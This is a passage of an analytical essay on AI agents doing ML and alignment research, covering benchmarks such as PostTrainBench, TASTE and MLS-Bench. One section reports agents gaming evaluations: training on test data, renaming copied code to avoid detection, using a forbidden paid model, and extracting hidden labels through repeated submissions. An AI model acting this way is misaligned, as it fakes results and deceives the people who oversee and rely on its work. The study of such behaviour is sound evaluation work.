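| GPT-5.6 Sol (tested by November 2026) | 36.2 | 66% |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 (November 2026) | 39.0 | 72% |
| Official models | 51.1 | 100% |

In April 2026 the best agents scored between 25% and 28%, according to Clark. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a top score of 27.9%, just under half of the gap. The last two agent scores in the table come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper by researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions.

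The first gains were probably the easiest. Base models often fail a benchmark because they answer in the wrong format, and simple training on examples fixes this. Even without training, putting a few worked examples in the prompt raises the base models' score from 7.5 to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily and to need more advanced methods beyond it, such as learning from a stronger model or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The newest results have passed that range.

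Some of the newest gain comes from how people design the scaffold. TrainExplorer's developers noticed that agents tend to pick a familiar method at the start and then only adjust it. Rank and colleagues had seen the same habit in their tests, where every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers) and many wrote version after version of the same script. TrainExplorer first has an agent read a library of more than 300 papers and list possible strategies. It then changes only one component of the training process at a time, so that a change in the score has one likely cause. With the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, TrainExplorer scored 39.0 and the standard Claude Code scaffold scored 31.7. TrainExplorer also switched strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. On the smallest base model, removing the reading stage lowered the score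 from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule lowered it to 34.2.

Agents have beaten the official models on narrow benchmarks. In Rank and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's version. By November several agents had passed the official models' average on that benchmark. But Google used far more computing power to build a general-purpose assistant, while the agent only had to improve one score. Nobody asked human engineers to spend the same ten hours on that benchmark alone, so the comparison with human-tuned models overstates how well the agents did on function calling and probably understates how well they did overall.

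### Anthropic's speed test

Anthropic gives each new model a simpler task. The model gets a program that trains a small language model on ordinary processors (CPUs), and has to make it run as fast as possible. The score is the average speedup over the original program. Clark lists the results:

| Model | Date | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5× |
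| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52× |

A human researcher is expected to need four to eight hours to reach 4×. The best score rose about eighteenfold in eleven months, doubling roughly every two and a half months.

Large speedups are less different than they sound. A 4× speedup removes 75% of the running time, 30× removes 96.7% and 52× removes 98.1%. The starting program evidently had a lot of waste, and the code that labs use for their large training runs should have much less, since engineers have already worked on it. The human figure also doesn't show how far a good engineer would get in a week. The result still matters for judging what agents can do, because finding out why a program is slow and rewriting it is daily work in a lab. Anthropic can also check the answer with almost no effort, so people can delegate this sort of job with little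 supervision.

### Automated alignment researchers

Speeding up a program is close to ordinary engineering, but Anthropic has also set a scored task on a problem from alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, studies how to train a strong model when the only supervisor available is a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

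Their main dataset asks which of two chatbot replies is better, much as the Chatbot Arena competition did. The weak model labels the training data, with many mistakes, and the strong model has to learn from those labels. The metric is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's score)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had seen the correct answers.

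Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days. Each had its own computing environment, and they shared code and findings through a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

The human baseline is rather thin, since it comes from two people adjusting known methods for a week. It is a fair benchmark for that amount of work, but little evidence of what a larger team would have found. People also contributed to the agents' success by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment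 Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score. Too much guidance also hurt, as agents with a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could decide for themselves when to run a small experiment first.

Wen and colleagues then tested the methods on other datasets. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on a maths dataset and 0.47 on a coding dataset, where it was about twice as good as the human methods. The second method they tried recovered 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

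In a trial at production scale, the researchers used one of the agents' ideas to train Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released as a product, on the company's own training infrastructure. The improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method depends on how strongly the base model already prefers one reply to the other, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of reading out the preferences would have helped. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in their more technical account Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

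### A second try on a production model

After the failure with Sonnet 4, Anthropic ran another experiment, in which Claude agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. The agents worked on one kind at a time, and their score for each came from a set of public benchmarks. The rules excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and a monitoring agent read each proposal before it ran.

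For all ten, the agents found methods that improved the target benchmarks. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed an average of 20%. But the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, and the best of them came much closer to the agents than the average did. Anthropic regards the result mainly as support for having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

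Anthropic then moved to a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of the company's alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version.

This result is much better evidence about frontier work than the trial with Sonnet 4, because the model was large, recent and meant for real use. In the first production trial, Wen and colleagues moved a finished method from small models to a large one, whereas in the second the agent could experiment on the large model and see its score there. That suggests agents do better when they can experiment directly on the target model, which is also more expensive for a frontier lab.

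Anthropic acknowledges gaps in the experiment. The experiment covered only failures that already had a benchmark, and some dangerous failures are too rare or too new to have one. The researchers checked only a limited set of general abilities for damage. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often do. Even a task with a clear score can have requirements that are hard to include in the score. Wen and colleagues mention whether a method uses hardware efficiently and whether it fits a lab's existing infrastructure.

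### When agents beat the score instead of the problem

Many scored research tasks have no equivalent of Kaggle's private leaderboard, and agents have taken advantage of that.

Rank and colleagues forbade agents to train on the test questions and had a language model check each run for violations. It raised 23 flags for contamination. One agent copied all 448 questions of the science benchmark into its training data ten times and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6, the best-performing agent in the main comparison, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions taken from the coding test, which made the copying harder to spot. Another agent noted early in its run that it was not allowed to use a paid model to generate training data, but used one anyway about four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training.

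Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, so the cheating that the checker caught did not raise the results. But the checker can miss cheating. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which scored the 89% in function calling, repeatedly trained on the answers to that benchmark in other runs, because the dataset's public "train" file contains the test. The 89% may well come from a clean run, but it is not very reliable.

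Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers off the agents' computers and gave the agents only a score for each submission. The agents found ways around this too. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted the hidden labels one at a time by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. A Kaggle participant used the same trick in the lung-cancer competition. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

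None of the researchers had predicted these particular hacks, but they detected and disqualified the entries. In Anthropic's later experiment, 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) contained attempts to cheat. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should use entirely new datasets to test what automated researchers discover. They also expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work towards without overfitting.

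## Choosing the question, the data and the measure

Designing an evaluation for agents is much like the work a Kaggle host does before a competition opens. The host usually starts with a vague need and has to turn it into a question that a file of predictions can answer. The host then has to find data for which somebody already knows the right answers, clean them, and decide which part to hide. Finally, the host picks a metric to stand in for the need. Competitors work to improve their scores on that metric and trust that the host chose well.

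A 2021 competition on brain tumours shows how this can go wrong even when the question matters and the host knows the subject.

### The brain tumour competition

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer. Doctors treat it with temozolomide, which damages the DNA of tumour cells, but the MGMT gene produces a protein that repairs the damage. In some tumours a chemical change called methylation has silenced this gene, and the drug helps these patients more. Identifying them requires surgery, so a model that could do it from an MRI scan would be very useful.

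*Advancing Precision*, a review of the contest series that this one belonged to, names the hosts as the Radiological Society of North America and two other medical societies. The hosts decided that teams would predict the probability that a patient's MGMT gene was methylated. They gathered training data from several hospitals on 585 patients, each with a confirmed diagnosis, a known MGMT status and four conventional types of MRI scan. The scores were AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with a methylated gene than to a randomly chosen patient without one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

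The competition drew 1,555 teams, and the winner's AUROC was 0.62, even though earlier results had made the question look answerable. Researchers had worked on it for over a decade, and published models had reported accuracies from 62% to 95%, mostly on small groups of patients from a single source.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of MRI-Based Models to Predict MGMT Promoter Methylation in Gliomas*, tested the winning model on 400 patients from their own hospital in Seoul. It scored 0.56, and the second-placed model scored 0.51. With 400 patients, the score of a model that guesses has a standard error of about 0.03, so the winning model may have found a signal, but one too weak for doctors to use. Kim and colleagues also trained 420 models of their own, and about 80% of these did not differ significantly from chance in accuracy.

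The most likely explanation is that conventional scans barely show MGMT methylation. Kim and colleagues note that models can identify a change in a different gene, IDH, from the same kinds of scan with 87% to 92% accuracy. They do not rule out other causes, such as too few patients or differences between hospitals. They suggest that scans measuring blood flow and the movement of water in tissue might show the methylation better. Only the host could have acted on that suggestion, because the teams had to use the scans they were given.

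### What the winners had no reason to notice

Kaggle ranks teams against one another, so it awards the same number of medals whether the best score is 0.62 or 0.92. Under its usual rules, about 155 teams in this competition finished high enough for a medal. Suppose one team had worked out in the first week that the scans probably did not contain the answer. That would have been the most useful thing to tell the doctors, but it would not have improved the team's rank. The team's best strategy would still have been to submit the file with the highest validation score.

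A careful competitor would probably have suspected the truth, because validation scores close to 0.5 are easy to notice. But following up would have meant finding new patients, comparing many models with chance, and checking whether scans reveal other genes, as Kim and colleagues later did. None of this improves a submission. If the data contain a leak, as with the free-pizza requests in MLE-bench, the incentive is worse, because a team that notices the leak can gain by exploiting it.

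The contest as a whole did produce knowledge, because the failure of 1,555 teams to find a reliable signal is decent evidence that the signal is weak or missing. But someone outside the contest had to read the leaderboard to draw that conclusion.

The brain tumour competition is also one of the 75 in MLE-bench. The paper *The FM Agent* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.66 for five agents on it. The top figure, an average of three runs, is above the 2021 winner's score and so would count as a gold medal. If the test set is the usual tenth of the training data, it has about 59 patients, and random guessing would give an AUROC with a standard error of nearly 0.08. The five agents would then be only one to two standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A gold medal here therefore does not show whether the agent would have noticed that the question had no good answer.

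### Two kinds of research taste

People in AI call the missing ability research taste, and the term covers two judgments. Question choice is deciding which questions are worth pursuing. Experiment choice is deciding which experiments to run to learn the most about a chosen question. In the tumour case, asking whether scans could replace a tissue test was question choice. Running the winning model on patients from another hospital was experiment choice, and a good one, because doctors learned more from that one quick test than they would have from another month of tuning.

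The distinction matters because experiment choice is much easier to measure than question choice. When the question is fixed, a tester can count how much computing a researcher needs to reach a given result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) used this measure to compare models with human experts on experiment choice alone. Question choice has no such score, so testers need a substitute for the right answer. They have mostly used expert opinion or the papers that a field went on to publish.

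### Judging other people's questions

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used the opinion of experts. Their benchmark, published by Anthropic in August, measures whether a model prefers the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. They built it in several steps:

1. They took 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship, and had Claude Opus 4.6 work out what question might have led to each.
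2. After editing and adding to these questions, they kept 45 and had Opus 4.6 write three new proposals for each, 135 in all.
3. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores.

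One of the questions comes from a lab's version of the tumour problem. A team's benchmarks keep showing strong defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, yet new attacks succeed in real use. The team wants to know what research would help. Somebody has to notice that the benchmarks no longer measure how well the defences work in practice, and then decide what to measure instead.

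The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers chose the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, the best result among 19 models. The other 18 all scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on ordinary agent benchmarks.

Even the 60% is uncertain. With 92 pairs, the standard error for a model that guesses is about five percentage points. The best of 19 models guessing independently would average about 60%, for the same reason that the best of 100 Kaggle submissions has an inflated score. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose with more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder format where it scored one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

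That last figure implies that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the models, which dwelt on how well a proposal answered the question even though the instructions told everyone not to. Removing the question improved the models' results on these pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are very few, but this looks like a fault that developers could fix, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

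The human figure of 77% is how often experts agree on the clearest cases after discussing them, which the models had no chance to do. When the researchers first scored proposals alone, their preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when the researcher was strongly confident, and the two-point gap raised it further. On an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to match.

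Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Misreading the proposal accounted for 17%. More evidence could settle disagreements about facts, and closer reading could settle those caused by misreading, but it is not clear what would settle a disagreement about how much novelty matters.

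### Coming up with questions

Thinking of a research proposal is harder than judging one. To test how well AI agents do it, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had them search a collection of the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and write proposals. The areas were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. The experiments produced more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers compared the proposals with the papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

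For the comparison, a language model reduced each paper and proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper agreed on each part. Rare agreements count for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on some part, a match on it has the weight

w = −log₂ p

Among papers on machine learning systems, 28% share a problem with another paper and 4% share an approach. Matching an approach is rarer, so it has a weight of 4.6, compared with 1.8 for matching a problem.

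The human papers scored only 11% to 14% when compared with one another, because people rarely have the same idea. The agents averaged 18% of that level, or about 2% in absolute terms. Their citations came closer, at about 26% of the human level. Having them write up to 17 times as many proposals helped little.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions a field is working on but fail to turn them into the concrete approaches people take. As part of their evidence, they counted the distinct tasks and methods in proposals on automated research from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each set of proposals was as large as the set of human papers.

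| Who wrote them, and with what help | Distinct tasks | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no direction | 36 | 103 |
| Agents with a map of the field's most common directions | 39 | 114 |
| Agents that each received a topic | 125 | 191 |
| Agents with a topic and access to one another's earlier proposals | 192 | 220 |
| Human researchers | 200 | 268 |

The bottom rows support the conclusion, but the top rows are less encouraging about question choice. When the agents chose their own topics, they worked on only 36 tasks, while people worked on 200. Telling the agents how crowded each direction was made almost no difference. They spread out only when the researchers assigned topics, just as the agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment did when people gave each one a starting direction. In both cases, people did part of the host's job by helping to choose what the agents worked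 on.

The results are similar for problems alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problem of about 1% to 3.5% of the human papers, depending on the area and the help it had, while 19% to 28% of the human papers matched another human paper's problem. Llama 4 Scout, an older model, did better, reaching roughly a third of the human level on every part.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* reports that LLMs' ideas clustered around bridging existing lines of work and combining methods, while the ideas in human papers took a wider range of forms.

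The main weakness of *IdeaTaste* as evidence about frontier systems is that its six models are all small, cheap or old by the standards of late 2026, and none is a leading lab's strongest. A test in political science did include the strongest models. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), graders compared proposals by 19 models, up to Claude Fable 5.2, with published papers by the political economist James Snyder, without being told which was which. The graders usually preferred the 2026 models' study designs to Snyder's, but mostly found their questions less valuable.

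### Is agreement a fair test?

All of these tests reward a model for agreeing with people. A model would lose points for disagreeing with ten safety researchers, even if it were right, or for proposing a good question that nobody takes up for years. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, raises a version of this objection, calling expert panels and AI judges subjective and disconnected from real impact. Jiang's method matches AI-generated ideas with papers that appear over the following 30 months and scores the ideas by those papers' citations and venues. The *Proof of Time* benchmark similarly takes its answers from later citations, awards and shifts in researchers' interests.

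Checking proposed research questions against later papers requires no panel of judges. But those papers record what researchers chose to study, and researchers follow fashions and funding, so a good question that everyone overlooked would match no paper.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether their agents had spotted such questions. Eleven reviewers read 96 of the proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing the source of each. On a 100-point scale for expected success, proposals that matched a human paper scored 15 points below the human papers, and proposals that matched nothing scored 26 points below. If the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they should have scored at least as high as the matched ones.

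This is a reasonable reply, with two gaps. First, both groups of proposals were the same 11 points behind in the reviewers' overall ratings, so the case for "weaker" rests on feasibility and expected success. Second, the review was nominally blind, but reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, and they may expect less of work they think a machine wrote. The results in *IdeaTaste* also raise a doubt about its own measure. Llama 4 Scout matched more human ideas than any other model, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, so resembling the field's later work is evidently different from writing good proposals.

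Baig and colleagues answer the objection differently. They accept that expert opinion is a stand-in, but argue that there is nothing better for research with no checkable result, so they kept the cases where experts tend to agree. They add that a model that could predict experts' judgments would be useful even if the experts were sometimes wrong, because it could provide some of the feedback that researchers now give one another. This argument supports using the benchmark to measure whether a model can replace a colleague's feedback, but the benchmark can't identify a model whose judgment is better than the experts'.

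At present that limit matters little, because some of the models' answers are wrong whether or not the experts are right. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave to its preferred proposal changed by up to 25 percentage points. Order has no bearing on quality, so at least one of the two probabilities was wrong, whichever proposal was better. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to score lower on the benchmark.

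The deeper worry is that there may be little to agree about. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among their human graders on the quality of questions, and they wonder whether quality in this sense is a meaningful concept in the study of politics. The 53% in *TASTE* suggests something similar for safety research, at least for quick judgments. AI research has an advantage over the study of politics because some questions eventually lead to measurably better models. But the improvement may come years later, and it depends on how well people carried out the work as well as on the question.

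### Leaving the questions to people

If question choice is the weak point, people could keep choosing the questions and leave the rest to AI. Labs already work this way to some extent. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* summarises an article in which the Anthropic Institute describes Claude as matching or surpassing people at writing code and running experiments. According to the article, people still judge which problems are worth doing and when to drop a direction. Competition medals are more relevant evidence under this arrangement, because they test a larger share of the work the AI would do.

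How much faster research would go depends on how much time the choosing takes. If choosing takes a share c of a project's hours, and AI does everything else s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

If c is a tenth and s is 10, the project goes about 5 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup could not exceed 10. If c is a half, the limit is 2. Nobody has measured c for frontier research, and it would probably change as experiments got faster, because a lab could then run many more projects, and each would need a question, data and a measure.

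AI could also help with the choosing by writing many proposals for people to pick from. Baig and colleagues tried this in December 2025, with an earlier system than the one behind *TASTE*. The system wrote 40 proposals, and the three researchers entered two of them in the real selection for the fellowship without telling the reviewers that an AI had written them. Nobody noticed. One came last, and the other came 37th out of 74 in a field written by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Baig and colleagues read this partly as a sign that models can produce good proposals and partly as a sign that reviewers can tell only so much in up to 30 minutes, but two proposals are too few to settle which explanation is right.

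A harder problem is that these choices have to be revisited after the work starts. The hosts of the tumour competition picked an important question, sensible data and a standard metric, but it still took a separate team, with its own patients, to show that the winning score had almost no clinical meaning. Agents that look for ways around a metric, as Wen and colleagues' agents did, make such checks more necessary and harder to do. A person who chooses the questions also has to keep checking whether the measure still reflects the aim, on every project the agents run and about as fast as they produce results.

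## Inventing a method rather than tuning a known one

Once someone has settled the question, the data and the measure, a researcher still needs a method that gives good answers. Often a known method works well after some adjustment, such as a longer training run or deeper decision trees. Competitors are very good at this tuning. AI research needs it too, but it also needs new methods.

Tuning a known method and inventing a new one both raise the score, so a score on one problem doesn't show which one a team did. Unlike tuning, a new method keeps its advantage on other data and at larger scale. Suppose a team cuts an image model's error from 10% to 9% by training it for longer. With other photos or a larger model, the best length of training will be different, and the team has to search again. If the team gets the same gain from a new kind of layer that also helps with other photos and larger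 models, anyone can use it.

The comparison with older methods is fair only if they have also been properly tuned, because almost any method beats a poorly tuned one. The method also has to be new. Ensembling improves scores on nearly any data, but a team that averages five models today is using a known technique.

Many cases fall between tuning and invention. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts by AI models to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two of the models, one of them a Claude Opus, got most of their gains by shortening a training schedule that was longer than necessary, and most of the rest by adjusting other settings. The post calls such changes "shallow", a term from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Both models considered progressive resizing, which means training on small images first and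 larger ones later, but neither tried it. Anthropic's Fable tried it and broke the record. Fable's run went beyond tuning, but its main idea wasn't new, since people had used progressive resizing in speed contests by 2018.

### Two contests that rewarded invention

It would be convenient if competitions rewarded only tuning, but at least two famous ones did not.

The ImageNet contest ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Teams got about 1.2 million labelled photos and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A model could make five guesses per photo, and its error was the share of photos for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with an error of 15.3%. The runner-up scored 26.2% by averaging several classifiers that worked on hand-designed image features, much as winning teams do on Kaggle.

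The Toronto team also used an ensemble, but it explains only a small part of the lead. A single one of its neural networks had an error of 18.2%, already eight points lower than the runner-up's. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduced the error to 16.4%, and adding two more trained on a larger collection of photos reduced it to 15.3%.

The approach also worked on other data, with an error of 17.0% on the photos from the 2010 contest, compared with 25.7% for the best earlier result. Within two years nearly all the leading entrants were using networks of this type, and larger networks with more data kept doing better. It is harder to say whether the approach was new, because convolutional networks, the family it belongs to, date from the 1980s. The Toronto team made one much larger, trained it on two gaming GPUs, and added some recent techniques to speed up training and limit overfitting.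 Much of the team's contribution was showing that a method most of the field had set aside would work at a size nobody had tried.

CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so no team can look up the answers. The main metric is

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

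Each P is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 or 8 ångströms of their true position (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If 75% are within 1 ångström, 95% within 2 and all within 4, the score is 92.5. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4. On the hardest proteins, which resemble no known structure, it scored 87, compared with a best median of just under 60 in 2018.

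AlphaFold 2 also worked far outside the contest, and DeepMind later used it to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins. But the contest's host had chosen the problem. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) credits AlphaFold 2 and its successor with atomic accuracy, but notes that their limitations include fixed training data and the need for people to define the problem.

ImageNet and CASP each kept the same task for years, so a team could spend years on an idea before entering. The standard methods were also far from the best possible score, which left room for a much better method. A typical Kaggle competition lasts only months, and tuning and averaging models usually decide the ranking. Even in ImageNet and CASP, rank alone wasn't evidence of an invention, because some team finishes first every year. The signs of invention were the size of the winner's lead and how quickly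 others adopted its method.

MLE-bench is a poor place to look for either sign, because its medals only require matching scores that people reached mostly with standard techniques.

### What MLS-Bench allows an agent to change

A better test of invention gives the agent the best known methods at the start and checks whether it can beat them. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, May 2026) is such a test, with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, including language models, robotics, image generation and weather prediction. In each task the agent must improve one component of a working system, such as the optimizer or the formula that measures a model's errors during training. The agent gets the full code of at least three methods designed by people, including the strongest that Lyu and colleagues could reproduce.

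The rules are meant to leave the agent no way to raise its score except through a better method:

- **Edits.** The agent can change only the code for the component in question. Lyu and colleagues made this region just wide enough to write every strong published method in it. They then checked that each of those methods still achieved its published performance there.
- **Settings.** Choices that all methods share, such as the length of training, stay within fixed ranges. Choices that belong to the method stay open, such as the learning-rate schedule in an optimizer task.
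- **Model size.** Where the agent can change the model itself, a program counts its parameters and rejects it if it is too large.
- **Several settings per task.** Every method runs on at least three different datasets, environments or model sizes.

Some tasks would take too much computing at their original size, so Lyu and colleagues shrank them, but only to sizes at which the known methods still ranked in their published order. This gives some assurance that results carry over to larger scales, though a method could still rank well at the reduced size and fail at the size of a commercial model.

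The scoring makes transfer count. For a metric with a best possible value, the score is

((x − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ

Here x is the agent's result, "worst" is the weakest human method's result, and γ is chosen so that the strongest human method scores 0.5. Suppose the weakest method is 60% accurate, the strongest is 90% accurate and the limit is 100%. Then γ is about 2.4, so an agent with 85% accuracy scores 0.32 and one with 95% scores 0.72. The task score is the geometric mean over the settings, multiplied by 100, so an agent can't make up for failing on one dataset by doing very well on another. For example, a method that scores 0.6 in two settings and 0.05 in the third gets 26, whereas an ordinary average would give it 42.

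### How the agents did

An agent could take 20 actions and run three tests before submitting its final method. The strongest human methods averaged 42.6 rather than 50 because often no single method is best on every metric and in every setting.

| Model | After the first test | Final submission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.5 | 34.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5 | 27.8 |
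| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.1 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 16.5 | 23.2 |

All five gained seven or eight points by revising their first attempt, but none caught up with the human methods. An agent that had resubmitted the strongest human method in each task would have averaged 42.6, so on average the agents' changes made the results worse. The agent beat the human average in six of the 60 combinations of model and area. Three of those were in optimization and theory, where Opus 4.6 scored 50.1 against a human average of 41.3.

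The humans had much more time. Each human method is among the best that a field has published over several years, while an agent had three tests. Few researchers could beat the state of the art in three tries on a problem they had just been given. The five models also date from spring 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

Lyu and colleagues then compared a prompt that told the agent to invent a new method with one that told it to get the best result by ordinary engineering. The weaker models did better with the engineering prompt, especially after several rounds, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that tuning is easier for agents than invention. But the two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about equally well with either prompt.

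That could mean that the strongest models are now about as good at inventing as at tuning, or that they do much the same thing whatever the prompt asks for. The second explanation fits Opus 4.6 better, because the experts who reviewed the submissions found that it favoured careful tuning over redesign. They described Gemini 3.1 Pro as making the boldest changes but rarely explaining why they should work. Across all five models, the experts mostly saw agents recombine ingredients from the human methods and present the result as new, and they rarely found a component that was actually new.

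Lyu and colleagues checked this impression by measuring how much each submission's code overlapped with each human method. They then averaged the human methods' scores, weighted by overlap, to get the score they would expect if an agent did about as well as the methods it copied from. The agents' actual scores rose with this expected score, most clearly for the three weakest models.

The cap on model size mattered because without it, some agents made the model larger, and some of those larger models beat the best human method. That would be a legitimate way to win a Kaggle competition, but it would not be evidence of a better method.

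### More search, and worse results on hidden data

If three tests are too few, an agent could be allowed far more. Lyu and colleagues tried four ways of using more computing on some of the quicker tasks. They sampled many independent first ideas, gave the agent more rounds, ran an evolutionary search that mutates and selects programs, and kept training the model on the results of its experiments. Sampling and extra rounds often helped on the simpler tasks, but the gains soon levelled off. On a harder deep-learning task, neither matched the best human method.

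For the evolutionary search and the continued training, Lyu and colleagues hid one of the three settings. Scores held steady or improved on the two visible settings but fell on the hidden one. The agents had found changes that suited the two datasets they could see.

In most Kaggle competitions, the hidden test behind the private leaderboard is another random sample of the same data. A trick that works only on one company's customers or one hospital's scanner will therefore do well on both the public and private leaderboards. The same trick fails in MLS-Bench, where the hidden setting is a different problem. A competition with a properly hidden test can show that a model generalises to more of the same data, but not whether its method would work on other problems.

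Improvements from ordinary revision carried over better than those from more extreme search. Lyu and colleagues marked one setting in each task as unusual in advance, and for most models the gap between that setting and the others shrank from the first attempt to the final one.

### Sharing out a computing budget

Labs that train large models have to test most ideas at small scale. Lyu and colleagues set up a miniature version of this problem with five language-model training tasks.

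In the standard version of these tasks, an agent gets three full runs with a model of 345 million parameters. In the new version, the agent could divide the computing from the first two runs as it liked. It could choose among models of 51, 124, 199 and 345 million parameters and decide how much text to train each on, up to 20 tests in all. The cost of a run was

cost = N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. A run with the smallest model costs 51/345, or about 15%, of a full-size run on the same text. The budget would pay for 13 such runs, or more if the agent also cut the text.

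The agents had more options than before and mostly did worse. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of its budget. Opus 4.6 used a lot of its budget, at an increasing rate, and its score still fell. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of scientific judgment, because the agents could not tell which small runs would predict the results of a large one. But five tasks are a small sample, and the experiment cannot separate poor choices from bad luck in a few noisy runs.

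The cost of checking ideas may also explain why AI does so much better at invention in some other fields. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) note in *Can LLM Agents Discover?* that OpenAI reported in August that one of its models had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In mathematics, a program can check a formal proof quickly and with near certainty, so a system can generate many ideas and keep the one that works. There is no inexpensive and reliable way to check an idea for training large models.

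### Unusual solutions to Kaggle problems

Bhushan and colleagues studied whether agents do anything original in Kaggle competitions. They took ten competitions from MLE-bench, including ones on cassava leaf disease, essay scoring and the pressure in a ventilator. For each, they had between 877 and 3,747 notebooks of code that competitors had published. They ran agents with two models, GPT-5 and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, for up to eight hours and ten successful attempts per run.

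To measure how far a solution differed from what people had tried, they used a three-step procedure:

1. A language model summarised every solution, human or AI, so that differences in coding style would not count.
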